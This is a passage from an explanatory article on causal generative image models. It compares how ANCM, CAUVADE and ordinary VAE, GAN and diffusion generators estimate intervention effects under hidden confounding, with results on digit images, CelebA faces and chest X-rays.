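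In face images, ANCM made people look older without changing their sex, while DEAR and an ordinary conditional VAE sometimes turned women into men. The published ANCM images are also sharper than DEAR's, but Pan and Bareinboim used a diffusion model to refine the images from ANCM and the conditional VAE, so the sharpness isn't evidence that the causal model improves realism.

### When a hidden factor affects both the attribute and the image

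If a hidden factor affects both the attribute and its apparent effect, even the average result of an intervention may be undetermined. *A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation Under Unobserved Confounding* (Chen, Ruan and Zhang, 2026) illustrates this with pictures of the digits 0 and 1 on green or blue backgrounds, where a hidden variable influences both the digit and the colour.

Suppose we force every picture to show a 1 and ask how many backgrounds would be blue. About 42 per cent of the training pictures already show a 1 on blue, and these would stay as they are. Another 46 per cent show a 0. If they had shown a 1 instead, all of them might have been blue, or none. The answer can therefore be anything from 42 to 88 per cent. (These limits are called Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski.)

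The researchers built the dataset, so they knew the true answers:

| Share of blue backgrounds | Forced to show 0 | Forced to show 1 |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Possible range | 0.28–0.82 | 0.42–0.88 |
| Conditional VAE | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Conditional GAN | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Diffusion model | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| ANCM | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| CAUVADE, four settings | 0.49–0.72 | 0.54–0.83 |

The ordinary generators mostly reproduced the misleading link in the training data. ANCM was nearly right for the 1s but not for the 0s. Retraining it from different random starting points barely changed its answers, so agreement between runs is not evidence that an answer is correct.

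CAUVADE, a VAE that represents the hidden factor as a set of clusters, is designed to produce several answers. A training weight controls the uncertainty in assigning an image to a cluster. Changing this weight changes the predicted effect of an intervention much more than it changes the fit to the observed images.

CAUVADE's range can miss the true answer, so it should not be treated as a margin of error. For pictures forced to show a 0, the range is 0.49 to 0.72, but the true answer is 0.40. Chen and colleagues state that the method isn't guaranteed to find every possible answer.

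CAUVADE did no better on faces. The researchers resampled CelebA so that a hidden factor, the "attractive" label, distorted the link between youth and heavy make-up. In the skewed data, 31 per cent of young people wore heavy make-up, compared with 46 per cent of the others. The true effect of an intervention was the opposite, with 46 per cent wearing heavy make-up if everyone were young and 33 per cent if nobody were. In all four of its settings, CAUVADE estimated the first figure to be at most about 2 points above the second, and ANCM also found almost no difference.

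Chen and colleagues also tested image quality on chest X-rays, using a reference set without the hidden link so that removing the link would not worsen a generator's score. The average FID was 284 for CAUVADE, 355 for a VAE and 408 for ANCM. All three scores are poor, so the ranking is weak evidence of how a stronger image network would perform with the same causal model.
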